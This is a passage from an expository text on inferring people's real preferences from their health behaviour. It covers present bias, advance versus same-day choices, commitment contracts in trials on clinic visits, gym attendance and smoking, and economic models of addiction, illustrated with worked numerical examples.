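- List every combination of parameters that fits about equally well. If the search stopped at the first good one, say so.
- Keep predictions of behavior separate from judgments about what is good for the patient.
- Say what further evidence would change the answer.

For the refill patient, the report might say that a small payment would raise the collection rate from 41% to 65% under either explanation, but that the records can't show whether the patient would be better off. That depends on how the patient feels about having the tablets at home, which the clinic could ask about.

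## Compare choices made in advance with choices made on the day

Records of what people do cannot show how present-biased they are without further assumptions, and *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) shows that the same is true of records of when they do it. A choice made a week ahead gives new information because $\beta$ then multiplies both the burden and the benefit, and so cannot change the decision from yes to no.

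### What an advance choice adds

Return to the three patients who each take their tablet on 45% of days. Suppose their clinic also asks them, many times, whether they want to take the tablet on a particular day next week. On the day, taking it scores $\beta b - c$. A week ahead it scores $\beta(b-c)$, so

$$P(\text{yes in advance}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(b-c)}}.$$

| Patient | β | b | c | Says yes a week ahead | Takes it on the day |
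|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (present-biased) | 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 45% |
| B (cares little) | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 45% | 45% |
| C (side effects) | 1 | 2 | 2.2 | 45% | 45% |

A now stands out. The clinic can turn each percentage back into a score by taking the logarithm of the ratio of yes to no, which gives 0.4 for A's advance choices and −0.2 for A's choices on the day. The gap between the two is

$$\beta(b-c) - (\beta b - c) = (1-\beta)\,c.$$

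The gap does not depend on the benefit. If the clinic knows that A's burden is 1, the gap of 0.6 means that $\beta$ is 0.4. The score on the day then gives $0.4b - 1 = -0.2$, so $b$ is 2, and both $\beta$ and $b$ match A's true values.

If the clinic wrongly assumes a burden of 1.5, it infers a $\beta$ of 0.6 and a benefit of about 2.2. But it still concludes that the tablet is worth taking by A's long-run standard, because $\beta(b-c)$ always has the same sign as $b-c$. To decide whether A would welcome help, the clinic mainly needs to know whether A says yes more often than no when asked in advance.

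B and C show no gap, which rules out present bias in this model but doesn't distinguish B from C, because $b - c$ is −0.2 for both. The clinic still has to ask them about side effects, or whether they would take a gentler drug next week. If that drug had a burden of 1, C would say yes 73% of the time, while B would still say yes 45% of the time.

The calculation assumes that ordinary discounting over a week is negligible ($\delta$ near 1), which seems safe. Its assumption that choices are equally noisy at both times is less safe. Suppose A's choices look random only because A has reasons the clinic can't see. If A knows those reasons a week ahead, present bias shrinks them along with everything else, and A says yes in advance 73% of the time. The clinic's formula would then give a $\beta$ of −0.2, which is impossible. If A learns the reasons only on the day, A might say yes in advance every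 time.

The most doubtful assumption is that nothing relevant happens between the two choices.

### Good reasons to change a plan

In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about 50% of people chose a healthy snack over an unhealthy one a week ahead. When the snacks arrived and the researchers unexpectedly let people switch, only 20% chose the healthy one. Many economists cite this as a clear case of time-inconsistency.

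Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, produce the same figures from people with no present bias at all. On 80% of days, these people like the unhealthy snack better by 1 unit. On the other 20% they feel gorged and like the healthy one better by 5. Someone who doesn't know which kind of day it will be should choose the healthy snack, since 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. If 38% of people don't know and the rest do, the share choosing the healthy snack in advance is

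$$0.38 + 0.62 \times 0.2 \approx 0.50,$$

and on the day it is 0.20. Everyone who switches goes from healthy to unhealthy, just as a theory of temptation would predict.

Medical plans can work the same way. A patient books a skin check because there is a one-in-five chance that a mole will have changed by then. Usually it hasn't, so the patient cancels. The clinic's records show someone who makes plans and drops them, but each decision was sensible given what the patient knew at the time.

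Strack and Taubinsky prove that this problem is general. Suppose the options lie on a scale, such as how much work to do, and people like an option less the further it is from their favorite. Then a pattern of changed plans rules out time-consistency only if, for some pair of options, people *always* reverse their earlier ranking when the day comes. In the version published in 2026, Strack and Taubinsky keep this result and note that such reversals are rare.

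Estimates of $\beta$ are just as sensitive to assumptions. In one of their examples, a person plans to split a job equally between two dates, but on average does 45% of it on the first. The usual assumptions give a $\beta$ of 0.82. Different assumptions about when the person learns how hard the work will be give 0.56 or 1.53 from the same choices. A $\beta$ above 1 would mean that the person gives extra weight to the future.

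The people in these examples are invented, but the available evidence suggests that real patients' tastes might also swing this much in a week. In a food experiment by Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, people's tendency to switch toward unhealthier food on one occasion had a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.33 with the same tendency on another. Strack and Taubinsky square these figures and conclude that stable differences between people explain 4% to 11% of the switching. That looks too low, because the usual measure of the stable share is the correlation itself, or 20% to 33%. On either estimate, most of the switching did not come from a lasting trait, so someone who drops one plan may well keep the next.

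Other experiments also suggest that not every changed plan is a lapse. In *Choice reversal without temptation* (2015), Casari and Dragone tracked people's plans over several dates. They found widespread reversals and a demand for flexibility, and concluded that impatience and present bias were not the only causes. In Halevy's *Time Consistency* (2015), participants chose between smaller rewards sooner and larger ones later, and at least half were time-consistent.

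The choice made in advance is sometimes the mistaken one. *Projection Bias in Effort Choices* (2021) models people who expect to feel in the future much as they feel now. Someone who is rested when planning will commit to too much work for a time when they will be tired, so dropping part of the plan can be an improvement. A patient who feels fresh on Sunday and plans five evening exercise sessions may be right to skip two of them.

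Strack and Taubinsky do offer a remedy, which is to measure both choices in money that arrives later. Suppose a patient would fill in a tedious health questionnaire next week for \$10, but would do it today only for \$25, with either payment arriving in a month. Since the money is in the future both times, $\beta$ shrinks it both times. Next week's questionnaire is also in the future, so its burden is worth \$10. Today's burden is immediate, so

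$$\beta \times 25 = 10,$$

and $\beta$ is 0.4. The researcher no longer has to guess the burden. People's moods still vary, so this only works with prices averaged over many days, and it requires that a dollar next month be worth the same to the patient whatever happens this week. That is reasonable for small sums, but less so for someone who may lose their job.

### Paying for a commitment in Punjab

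Signing a commitment contract is also a choice made in advance. In theory, these contracts appeal only to people who expect to be tempted, so economists have often treated demand for them as strong evidence that people have a goal and expect to fall short of it.

Bai, Handel and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Control and Demand for Preventive Health*, offered such contracts to about 1,700 people in rural Punjab, India, who had high blood pressure or a high risk of it. A doctor held a weekly clinic in each village and charged 30 rupees a visit. The medical advice was to go three times in six months. The researchers randomly chose which of three arrangements to offer:

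- **No contract.** People paid at each visit.
- **A fixed contract.** People paid 135 rupees at the start, more than half a day's minimum wage for farm work. Of this, 90 covered the three fees and 45 was a deposit, which they got back in installments of 15 at each visit.
- **A personalized contract.** People paid the 90 rupees and chose their own deposit, which could be zero.

Within each group, about half also received coupons that halved the fee.

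| Offer | Bought the contract | Made at least one visit |
|---|---|---|
| No contract, full price | – | 8.9% |
| Fixed contract, full price | 14% | 9.5% |
| Personalized contract, full price | 14% | 9.9% |
| No contract, half price | – | 14.5% |
| Either contract, half price | 26% (fixed), 39% (personalized) | 13.7% |

The contracts did not detectably raise attendance or lower blood pressure. Between 62% and 77% of buyers, depending on the contract, never went to the clinic.

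Bai and colleagues explain this by partial naivety. They fitted a beta-delta model to people's purchases and visits and estimated an average $\beta$ of 0.365. On average, people believed their $\beta$ would be 0.795.

To see how this gap can waste someone's money, suppose the later benefit of a visit is worth 100 rupees and the trip and the wait are a burden of 60. With the fee of 30, going is worth 10 by the person's long-run standard. But the person expects the benefit to feel like only 79.5 on the day, which is less than 90, so they expect to stay home unless they do something about it. Under the fixed contract they have already paid the fee and would get 15 back, so they expect going to feel worth

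$$79.5 + 15 - 60 = +34.5.$$

They buy the contract. When the day comes, the benefit feels like 36.5, and going is worth

$$36.5 + 15 - 60 = -8.5.$$

They stay home and lose the money. A deposit of 24 rupees a visit would have been enough to get them to go, but a person with these beliefs would never choose one. They think paying the fee in advance will get them to go (79.5 is more than 60), so under the personalized contract they choose a deposit of zero. More than 80% of the people who bought personalized contracts chose zero.

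Bai and colleagues checked several other explanations. Reminding people at home shortly before their contracts expired made no difference, so forgetting is unlikely to be the main cause. Buyers also had to work through what they would lose if they never went. But 12% of them later mentioned persuasion or social pressure as a reason for signing up. The researchers could not rule out that hearing about the dangers of high blood pressure raised people's interest for a few days.

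For these reasons, they say their estimate of $\beta$ is arguably too low. The model gives about 40% of people a $\beta$ of exactly zero, which would mean no future benefit, however large, could get them to the clinic. That is hard to believe in a place where farming is the most common occupation. The estimates they list from other studies range from 0.31 for buying mosquito nets in India to 0.9 for tasks in a laboratory. An analyst who took a $\beta$ from this literature to interpret Patient A's bottle log could infer a benefit anywhere from 0.9 to 2.6.

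The contracts probably left many buyers worse off. People with the full-price fixed contract made 47 of the 136 visits they had paid for, so each visit they made had to be worth at least 115 rupees for the group to break even. In simulations, raising the deposit from 15 to 45 rupees a visit turned an average loss of 5 rupees per person into a gain of 8. But that gain depends on buyers having stayed home because they underestimated their present bias. If they bought the contract to please a visitor, a larger deposit would only have cost them more.

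### Contracts to go to the gym less

One way to test whether demand for commitment is real is to offer people a commitment they shouldn't want. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) did this in *Who Chooses Commitment?* with 1,248 members of an American gym. Participants chose between \$80 for certain and \$80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. They also chose between \$80 for certain and \$80 only if they went 11 times or fewer. Most also faced similar pairs of choices with thresholds of 8 and 16 visits.

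At the thresholds of 8, 12 and 16 visits, 64%, 49% and 32% of people took the contracts to go more, and between 27% and 34% took the contracts to go less. Nearly half of the people who took a contract to go more also took the one to go less at the same threshold, so they can't have been using both to carry out a plan. People who took one contract were also more likely to take the other.

Carrera and colleagues found little sign that people had misread the questions. Those who expected to go often rated their chances as high under the first kind of contract and low under the second. Excluding the few people who failed attention or comprehension checks hardly changed the results.

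A better explanation is that people find these offers hard to evaluate, or like to say yes. Random errors do not cancel out in yes-or-no answers when few people truly want the thing on offer. Suppose 5% want a contract and 10% of all answers are mistakes. The share who accept is

$$0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 14\%,$$

nearly three times the share who want it. That is also the share who bought the full-price contracts in Punjab, although people there were spending their own money and probably took more care.

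The researchers then tried to make members' predictions more realistic. On average, members predicted 11.5 visits in four weeks without any payment, but made 7.2. The researchers showed a random half a graph of their past visits. In later rounds of the study, they also asked this group to estimate their own average from the graph, and told them that earlier participants had overestimated by about one visit a week. This fuller version made predictions more realistic and *lowered* demand for contracts to visit more often.

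If people bought commitment because they understood their own weakness, demand should have risen. But a realistic person also sees the risk of falling short. Someone with a 90% chance of reaching 12 visits would lose \$8 on average by giving up the guaranteed \$80, and someone with a 50% chance would lose \$40. People with a strong goal and an accurate view of themselves may therefore turn the contract down.

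This makes wanting commitment weak evidence of a reflective goal. People may accept a commitment contract by mistake or out of courtesy, and someone who badly wants to exercise may refuse one because they know work or illness could get in the way. Combining the two kinds of evidence doesn't solve the problem either. Strack and Taubinsky show that data on commitment contracts still don't identify $\beta$ when people's circumstances change between choices.

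The contracts did change behavior. Randomly assigning the 12-visit contract increased visits by 3.5 among people who had wanted it and by 4.0 among those who had not. So wanting the contract did not predict a larger change in behavior.

Carrera and colleagues recommend instead asking people how much money they would give up to receive a payment for each visit. A person without present bias who expects to go 13 times should value a payment of \$1 a visit at about \$13. The members expected to go 12.9 times with this payment, but valued it at \$18.30 on average. The extra \$5.38 suggests they wanted the payment partly because it would get them to the gym. Some of them may just have liked being offered an incentive, so the researchers prefer a more cautious figure that excludes the first dollar. By that measure, people would pay \$1.78 for each extra visit they expected an incentive to cause.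 The information about past visits raised the extra value people placed on incentives, as it should if they had become more aware of their present bias.

This method works for averages because people's errors in naming a price can go in either direction and cancel out. It is much less useful for one person. About a third of the individual results were negative, which, taken literally, would mean the member wanted to exercise less. Using the averages, the researchers estimated a $\beta$ of 0.55 and a believed $\beta$ of 0.84.

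### Impatience about effort and about money

If people discount future effort heavily, a clinic could use that tendency to help them exercise without asking them to predict their own behavior. In *Designing Incentives for Impatient People*, Aggarwal, Dizon-Ross and Zucker (2024) tested this idea in a trial of 3,192 people with diabetes or high blood sugar in Coimbatore, India. For 12 weeks, most of them could earn mobile phone credit by walking 10,000 steps a day.

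The basic scheme paid 20 rupees for each day a person reached the target. A "time-bundled" scheme paid the same daily rate, but only if the person reached the target on at least four days that week, or five in another version.

Suppose two days of walking are a burden of 10 each, and tomorrow's effort feels half as heavy as today's. A scheme that pays for each day separately has to pay 10 a day, or 20 in total, because each day the person compares that day's full burden with that day's pay. A bundled scheme can pay 15 at the end, and only for walking on both days. On the first day the whole job feels like a burden of 10 + 5 = 15, so the person is just willing to start. On the second day the remaining burden is 10 and the pay is 15, so the person finishes. This works even on naive people, because tomorrow's walk only has to seem easier to them today. But someone who doesn't discount future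 effort won't start, because the full burden of 20 exceeds the pay of 15.

In the trial, people on the bundled schemes reached the target about as often as people on the basic one. The five-day version cost 15% less because it paid nothing for days of walking in weeks that fell short. The figures in the appendix by Aggarwal and colleagues imply that the four-day version saved about 9%.

The researchers had also measured impatience about effort, by asking how much people agreed with statements such as "I'm continually saying 'I'll do it tomorrow'". Compared with the basic scheme, bundling raised the share of days on target by 3 percentage points among the more impatient half and lowered it by 3 points among the less impatient half. The two groups may differ in other ways, though the researchers found no sign that this explains the result. A person who steadily discounts all future effort would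 also respond to bundling in the same way, so the result isn't evidence of present bias in particular.

Impatience about money looked different from impatience about effort. The trial paid some people daily, some weekly and some monthly. If people were impatient for the credit, faster payment should have made them walk more, but it had no detectable effect (the estimate is somewhat imprecise). People who were impatient about effort were no more likely than others to be impatient about payments.

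This fits Chapman and colleagues' suspicion that people don't have a single discount rate for everything. So a system that asks patients about money may learn little about how they feel about taking a tablet that causes nausea today.

Cheaper incentives are not necessarily better for patients, either. Under a bundled scheme, a person who walks on three days out of seven gets some exercise but no pay. About half the people in the trial said they would prefer a bundled scheme to the basic one, although it could never pay them more for the same walking. Among those who did not choose both bundled versions, bundling lowered the share of days on target by 8.5 percentage points for people who gave patient answers to two questions about when to walk, but made almost no difference for those who gave impatient answers to both.

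### Which advance choices to collect

The best advance choices for a health system to collect are about the burden itself rather than money. For example, the system could ask a patient, "Would you like to do your physiotherapy exercises next Tuesday?" It should then repeat the question on Tuesday. Asking on a single day about both today and next week is not a substitute, because the answers can't show whether the patient sticks to the plan.

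Simple questions work better than elaborate ones. Aggarwal and colleagues first tried a standard laboratory method in which people divide walking between dates on a screen. Their participants, who were mostly older and had limited education, struggled with it. The method produced no usable estimate for 44% of them, and people did not follow through on the divisions they chose. The researchers got better results by asking whether people would rather walk 30 minutes today and 60 in a week, or 60 today and 20 in a week, for the same payment. About half chose the first option, accepting ten more minutes of walking to put most of it off. These people also walked somewhat less in ordinary life. To separate present bias from general impatience, the system would need to ask the same question with both dates in the future.

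The choice should have consequences, or it is just a stated aim. Experimenters usually tell people that chance will decide whether their early or late choice counts. But this makes today's burden uncertain when people choose, which may weaken the temptation the experimenters want to measure. Reddinger (2025) found far greater present bias when the consequence was certain. In an earlier version of the study, *Temptation* (2024), people divided work between two days. Once the first day arrived, more of them cut that day's share to a tenth or less when the outcome was certain than when it was left to chance. A clinic could avoid the lottery by letting a random half of its patients fix the length of an exercise session a week ahead and letting the other half decide on the day. This would measure the average patient's present bias, but not any one patient's. It also wouldn't be acceptable for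 medicines, since patients must always be free to refuse a dose.

Measuring present bias in one patient takes a long time. Suppose the clinic asks Patient A one advance question a week for a year and also has a year of records of bottle openings. The margin of error on A's gap of 0.6 would still be about 0.6 in either direction, so the clinic could barely tell A from someone with no present bias. Pooling 20 patients like A would cut the margin to about 0.13, but the clinic would have to know that they were alike. Daily questions would also help, if patients put up with them. A weekly question seems a reasonable start, if the clinic uses the answers first as a reason to talk to the patient and only later as a measurement.

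Some patterns should make a system distrust an advance choice:

| What the system sees | What it may mean | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The patient changes plans about equally often in both directions | Ordinary variation | Average over more days before concluding anything |
| A new symptom, test result or price came between the two choices | The later choice is better informed | Ask about next week again, now that the patient knows |
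| The patient agrees to nearly everything, including opposite offers | Politeness or confusion | Ask less often and more plainly, and make it easy to say no |
| The patient always plans when rested or free of symptoms | The plan underestimates the burden | Ask on a bad day as well |

The most useful time to ask patients about future doses may be just after they miss one. If a patient skips today's tablet and also says no to next week's, they have probably changed their mind or found the drug too unpleasant. If they still want next week's, they may just have had a bad day. When this happens on many ordinary days, present bias becomes a much more likely explanation. Whether the system should then follow the patient's plan or their repeated choice to skip doses is an ethical question that more data of this kind can't settle.

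## Read addictive behavior

Smoking a cigarette today increases the smoker's desire for one tomorrow, whereas skipping a blood-pressure tablet does little to change how a patient will feel about the next one. Repeated use of an addictive drug increases the desire for it and makes a given amount less satisfying. Users also come to associate the drug with particular places, people and moods, which can later trigger cravings. Stopping brings withdrawal, so the burden of quitting is immediate, and it is heaviest for people who have used the most.

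Economists have three main models of addictive behavior. These models can fit the same record of smoking but imply different answers about whether the smoker wants to smoke.

### A consistent plan

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, treat addiction as a plan that people make with open eyes and carry out as intended. Past use builds up a stock $S$, which fades when the person abstains. Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, write this as

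$$S_{t+1} = (1-f)(S_t + a_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the amount used in period $t$ and $f$ is the share of the stock that fades each period. If $f$ were 0.1 a day, someone who smoked 20 cigarettes a day would build up a stock of 180, and would still have 86 a week after quitting.

A larger stock makes the person worse off at any given level of smoking, but it also makes the next cigarette worth more, partly because it relieves a craving. In simplified form, a smoker buys a pack if

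$$e(S) > p + H.$$

Here $e(S)$ is the enjoyment and relief the pack brings now, $p$ is its price, and $H$ is the later harm after ordinary discounting. Becker and Murphy call the right-hand side the "full price".

Gruber and Köszegi put the harm that smokers do to themselves at about \$30 a pack, using standard estimates of the value of a life. If a pack costs \$5, a consistent planner who buys one must get more than \$35 worth of enjoyment and relief from it. A learner that assumed the smoker was a consistent planner would conclude that the person values smoking very highly and has no use for help with quitting.

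Even under this model, the learner needs the person's history. Suppose a pack of cigarettes is worth \$28 to two people who have never smoked, so neither starts. One of them then has a terrible year, which raises the value of a pack to \$38, and starts smoking. When the year ends, the accumulated stock keeps the value at \$36, so the person continues to smoke. The two people started with the same tastes, but a learner that left $S$ out of its reward model would infer that their tastes had always differed.

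Becker and Murphy write that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and that they would be even unhappier if someone stopped them from using the drug.

Their model predicts that smokers will cut back as soon as they learn of a future price rise, because they expect to smoke less once the price goes up and having already cut back will make that easier. Gruber and Köszegi tested this with American tobacco taxes, which states often pass months before they take effect. Between 1973 and 1996, 68 tax increases took effect at least one full month after they were passed. To measure smoking rates, they used birth records, which from 1989 included how much most new mothers smoked.

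Smoking fell after states passed a tax increase but before it took effect, which is evidence against the idea that smokers ignore the future altogether. The estimate was 2.3 times its standard error, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence, and the sample was women who had just given birth, who are not typical smokers.

### The same plan with present bias

Gruber and Köszegi keep Becker and Murphy's model and add present bias. In the simplified version, the smoker now buys a pack if

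$$e(S) > p + \beta H.$$

With a $\beta$ of 0.6, the \$30 of later harm feels like \$18, so anyone who gets more than \$23 from a pack will buy it. Someone who gets \$25 from it loses \$10 a pack by their own long-run standard. A learner that assumed a consistent plan would infer from the purchase that the pack was worth more than \$35 to them.

The tax evidence can't separate the two models, because a present-biased smoker also cuts back before a price rise. In principle, comparing smokers' responses to near and distant price rises would reveal $\beta$ and $\delta$. Gruber and Köszegi tried this, but their estimates were too imprecise to compare.

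A better test is whether people try to restrict their own later smoking and whether they predict it correctly. A consistent planner has no reason to restrict it and should predict it correctly on average. But smokers who want to quit do restrict themselves, by making bets with friends or announcing their plans so that failure will be embarrassing. In one study that Gruber and Köszegi cite, participants tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette they smoked above a daily limit.

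Young smokers also predict their own smoking badly. Among American high-school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% had quit by then. The predictions of those who smoked more than a pack a day were uninformative, since 74% of those who expected not to be smoking still were, compared with 72% of those who expected to be.

A defender of the consistent plan could call a failed attempt to quit an experiment. People don't know how hard quitting will be until they try, and if it's awful they may sensibly go back. Gruber and Köszegi reply that American smokers in the early 1990s tried to quit about once every eight and a half months, and that 54% of serious attempts failed within a week. It is hard to believe that people learn so slowly. The reply is weaker when circumstances have changed since the last attempt, for example if a new medicine has become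 available or a partner has also quit.

### Use that cues set off

In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) propose that people with an addiction often use the drug by mistake. In their model, experience with the drug makes people sensitive to cues that trigger these mistakes, and people know they are susceptible and try to manage it.

*From neuroscience to public policy* (2005) explains the neuroscience behind the model. The brain has a fast system that learns to forecast pleasure from cues. In experiments with monkeys, the dopamine system at first fired when a reward arrived. After repeated trials, it fired at the cue that came before the reward, and more strongly when the reward was larger. Addictive drugs act on this system directly, so it learns to forecast much more pleasure than the drug delivers. A person can override the resulting impulse by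 thinking about the consequences, but can't correct the forecast.

People can want a drug more than they like it. Injecting amphetamine into part of the brain's reward system made rats want a reward more but not like it more. Blocking dopamine in people who used amphetamine or nicotine did not reduce the pleasure they reported from the drug. Berridge and Aldridge similarly distinguish "decision utility", which drives choices and can be inflated by cues, from the utility a person then experiences. A learner that fits a reward model to choices recovers decision utility.

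In Bernheim and Rangel's model, a person is at any moment in either a "cold" mode, in which they choose what they prefer, or a "hot" mode, in which they always use the drug. If $h$ is the chance of being in the hot mode,

$$P(\text{use}) = h + (1-h)\,C,$$

where $C$ is 1 if the person would choose the drug in the cold mode and 0 otherwise. The cold mode has no present bias, so $C$ follows the same rule as in the consistent plan. The chance $h$ rises with past use and with the person's way of life, since an evening in a bar brings more cues than one at home.

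When someone buys a pack of cigarettes in the hot mode, the purchase is not evidence of what the pack is worth to them. But Bernheim and Rangel don't regard all drug use as a mistake. Many people use drugs without becoming addicted. Only about 15% of cocaine users, for example, become addicted within ten years of first use. Even people with an addiction sometimes use a drug because they prefer to.

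Bernheim and Rangel's best evidence is the timing of relapse. Withdrawal is worst at the beginning, yet people often relapse after it has passed, sometimes after years without the drug. Relapse is also more common among people who return to the places where they used to take it. American soldiers who were addicted to heroin or opium at the end of the Vietnam War relapsed much less than other young men with addictions, which Bernheim and Rangel attribute to a lack of familiar cues at home. Becker and Murphy discuss the same veterans but attribute their low relapse rate to the end of wartime stress, which had made the drug more valuable to them.

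In the model, $h$ must also fall over time. If 54% of attempts fail in the first week and the daily chance of relapse is constant, that chance is about 10.5%, and fewer than 4% of people would last a month. More people than that do, so either cues become less likely to trigger relapse the longer people abstain, as Bernheim and Rangel assume, or the people who remain after a week found quitting easier from the start.

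*Picoeconomics of Addiction* (2018) argues that cues can't explain every preference reversal, because some occur with nothing arousing present. Some people would choose a hypothetical \$50 now over \$100 in three years, but \$100 in nine years over \$50 in six. They still choose the \$50 when researchers delay both payments in the first choice by a month. The beta-delta model has trouble explaining this too, because both payments are then in the future and $\beta$ should no longer matter. Hyperbolic discounting easily explains these choices.

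The cue model and the present-bias model differ most clearly on what happens once a craving has begun. A present-biased smoker is still comparing options, so an immediate reward can change the decision, whereas a smoker in the cue model's hot mode will smoke whatever the reward. In the cue model, incentives can work only by changing what people do earlier, such as whether they go to the bar.

### How many smokers quit

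VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, in *Adult Smoking Cessation*, report American official figures for 2022. Bernheim and Rangel give similar figures for 2000.

| American smokers | Wanted to quit | Tried in the past year | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 70% | 41% (stopped for at least a day) | 4.7% (for more than three months) |
| 2022 | 67.7% | 53.3% | 8.8% (for at least six months) |

The share who wanted to quit hardly changed, but the share who succeeded nearly doubled, even though the 2022 standard was stricter. A system that inferred the wish to quit from success would have concluded, wrongly, that it had become much stronger. (The success rate also depends on whom one counts. The National Cancer Institute gets 9.6% from the same survey.)

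Differences between groups would also mislead such a system. In 2022, 67.8% of smokers with a graduate degree and 64.3% of those who had not finished high school wanted to quit, but 16.8% of the first group and 4.0% of the second succeeded. More educated smokers may have better access to treatment, less stress or fewer friends who smoke. Only 20.4% of uninsured smokers who tried to quit used counseling or medication, compared with 38.3% overall.

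The share of British smokers who seem to want to quit depends heavily on the question asked. According to the Office for National Statistics' *Adult smoking habits in the UK* (2025), 56.2% of smokers in Great Britain in 2024 intended to quit, but only 24.4% intended to within three months. In a University College London survey, 35% of smokers had tried to stop in 2025, as Drink and Drugs News reported in *More than a million people quit smoking last year* (2026). A health record that only says a smoker wants to quit omits when they intend to and whether they have tried.

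Some smokers may also say they want to quit because they think they should, and VanFrank and colleagues warn that this may have affected their survey. Their figures by age suggest that a stated wish to quit is a poor guide to who will try. Only 56.5% of smokers aged 18 to 24 wanted to quit, but 74.4% had tried in the past year. Among those aged 45 to 64, 69.9% wanted to quit and 47.5% had tried. The comparison is imperfect because the figure for attempts includes people who had already quit, and the estimate for young people's wishes is imprecise.

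About half of all smokers tried to quit within a single year, which is more than one would expect if they said they wanted to quit only to be polite. Their willingness to pay for help quitting is a better test of their sincerity.

### Paying people to abstain

In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman report the results of offering smokers in the Philippines a commitment contract called CARES. Smokers who accepted put their own money into a savings account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed; otherwise it went to charity.

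Only 11% of the smokers who received the offer signed up. But the whole group, including those who declined, was 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than smokers who received no offer. If the offer helped only the people who accepted it, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points (3 divided by 0.11). The difference remained in surprise tests at 12 months, after the money was no longer at stake.

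Lasting success doesn't show which model is right. In all of them, a few months without cigarettes shrinks the stock or weakens the cues, so a temporary incentive can have a lasting effect. But a model of a consistent planner has trouble explaining why smokers signed up, since the account could only cost them money.

In 2015, Scott Halpern and colleagues published a trial with 2,538 employees of the American pharmacy company CVS and their relatives and friends. Some could earn about \$800 for quitting smoking. Others had to deposit \$150 of their own money and would get it back, plus \$650, if they quit.

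| Offer | Accepted | Not smoking for six months |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | – | 6.0% |
| Rewards | 90.0% | 15.7% |
| Deposits | 13.7% | 10.2% |

The percentages in the last column include people who turned the offer down. Rewards did better overall because far more people accepted them. But among people who would have accepted either, Halpern and colleagues estimated that deposits had a success rate 13.2 percentage points higher than rewards (margin of error about 10 points). The National Academies' *Health* (2023) likewise concludes that deposits work very well for the few who take them but that rewards may do more good overall.

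A system might read the refusals as a sign that 86% of these smokers didn't really want to quit. That would be a mistake. If we treat the deposit as a single bet, it pays on average only for someone whose chance of success is above

$$\frac{150}{150+650} \approx 19\%.$$

Success rates in the trial were mostly below that, so a realistic person who badly wanted to succeed had good reason to say no, as with the gym contracts.

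Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, studied 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in India for three weeks. Payments that depended on staying sober reduced daytime drinking, as measured by a breathalyzer. Most drivers were willing to give up a substantial amount of money to receive these payments instead of unconditional ones. A consistent planner would take the larger unconditional payment and stay sober anyway if he wanted to. Some drivers may have chosen the incentives to please the researchers, but this would have been expensive for men on low incomes.

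This is strong evidence that many of the drivers wanted to drink less than they expected to, but it doesn't show why they expected to drink. Someone who knows he is present-biased would want the incentive, and so would someone who knows that seeing a liquor shop makes him crave a drink.

Clinics have also paid people to stay off illegal drugs. In a 1994 trial by Stephen Higgins and colleagues, 40 adults dependent on cocaine received behavioral treatment, and half could also earn vouchers for drug-free urine samples. Those with vouchers stayed off cocaine for an average of 11.7 weeks in a row, compared with 6.0 weeks for the others. In a trial published in 2005, Nancy Petry and colleagues tested cheaper incentives with 415 people who used cocaine or methamphetamine. Some of them could earn prize draws for each drug-free sample. About 19% of this group stayed drug-free for 12 weeks in a row,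 compared with about 5% of the rest.

These trials show that at least some people with an addiction can respond to incentives. They also suggest being careful about inferring that a person values a drug enormously from the damage they accept to keep using it. A consistent planner who lost a job and a marriage over cocaine would have to value it more than both, but a chance at a prize is sometimes enough to keep the same person away from it. Present bias explains this fairly naturally, because the prize is immediate and much of the damage comes later. The cue model can also explain it, if the prize gives people a reason to stay away from their dealer's street. The two explanations differ about what happens during a craving, but the trials didn't offer rewards then.

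### When the drug serves a purpose

The alternatives to the consistent plan discussed so far treat much addictive use as some kind of failure. The philosopher Hanna Pickard disputes this in *The Purpose in Chronic Addiction* (2012). She argues that people who keep using drugs for years usually do so to relieve severe distress, which is a rational thing to want. On her account, they choose drugs as a means to that end and are not compelled to use them.

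Pickard relies on surveys showing that drug and alcohol dependence peaks in adolescence and early adulthood and then falls steeply, as most people grow out of it. People who remain dependent tend to have other psychiatric disorders. If addiction were simply a chronic brain disease, it would be unclear why most people recover from it around the age of 30. If drugs relieve misery, the most miserable people should be the ones who keep using them.

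A system that learns values might label someone's drinking a lapse and help them stop, leaving them sober but in despair. A rickshaw driver may want to be sober at work and still want a drink in the evening for an aching back. In that case, both his payment choice and his drinking express something he values. Pickard's view is close to Becker and Murphy's remark about unhappiness, although she doesn't need their assumption that people forecast the consequences correctly.

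Psychiatric disorders may instead make impulses harder to override, in which case the same survey figures would fit the cue model. Treating the distress and seeing whether drug use falls would not distinguish the two explanations. Bernheim and Rangel count stress among the triggers of relapse, so the cue model could also explain a fall.

A second reply is that real relief can be a bad guide to whether the drug helps. Suppose a person who smokes 15 cigarettes a day has a mood of −3 before each one and −1 after, but would average 0 if they had never smoked. An app that measured mood before and after each cigarette would record a 2-point improvement 15 times a day. Yet the smoker always feels worse than they would have without the habit, because each cigarette mostly relieves withdrawal from the previous one. This reply is less plausible for someone who was already in great distress before they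 first used the drug.

Drug use that serves a purpose can also reflect present bias. A drink can relieve tonight's misery but make the week worse, and a person who gives tonight extra weight will drink more than they would choose in advance. Pickard's argument is most convincing against the assumption that continued use expresses nothing the person cares about, but it doesn't show that the person, thinking calmly, would accept the harm. A system that identifies the purpose has learned what any substitute for the drug would need to provide.

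### One smoker's relapse

Suppose Nina smokes 15 cigarettes a day and logs them in a health app. On January 10 she tells the app that she will quit on February 1. In the last week of January she cuts down to 11 a day, and she smokes none for the first nine days of February. On February 10 she smokes six at a party. Two weeks later she is back to 15 a day.

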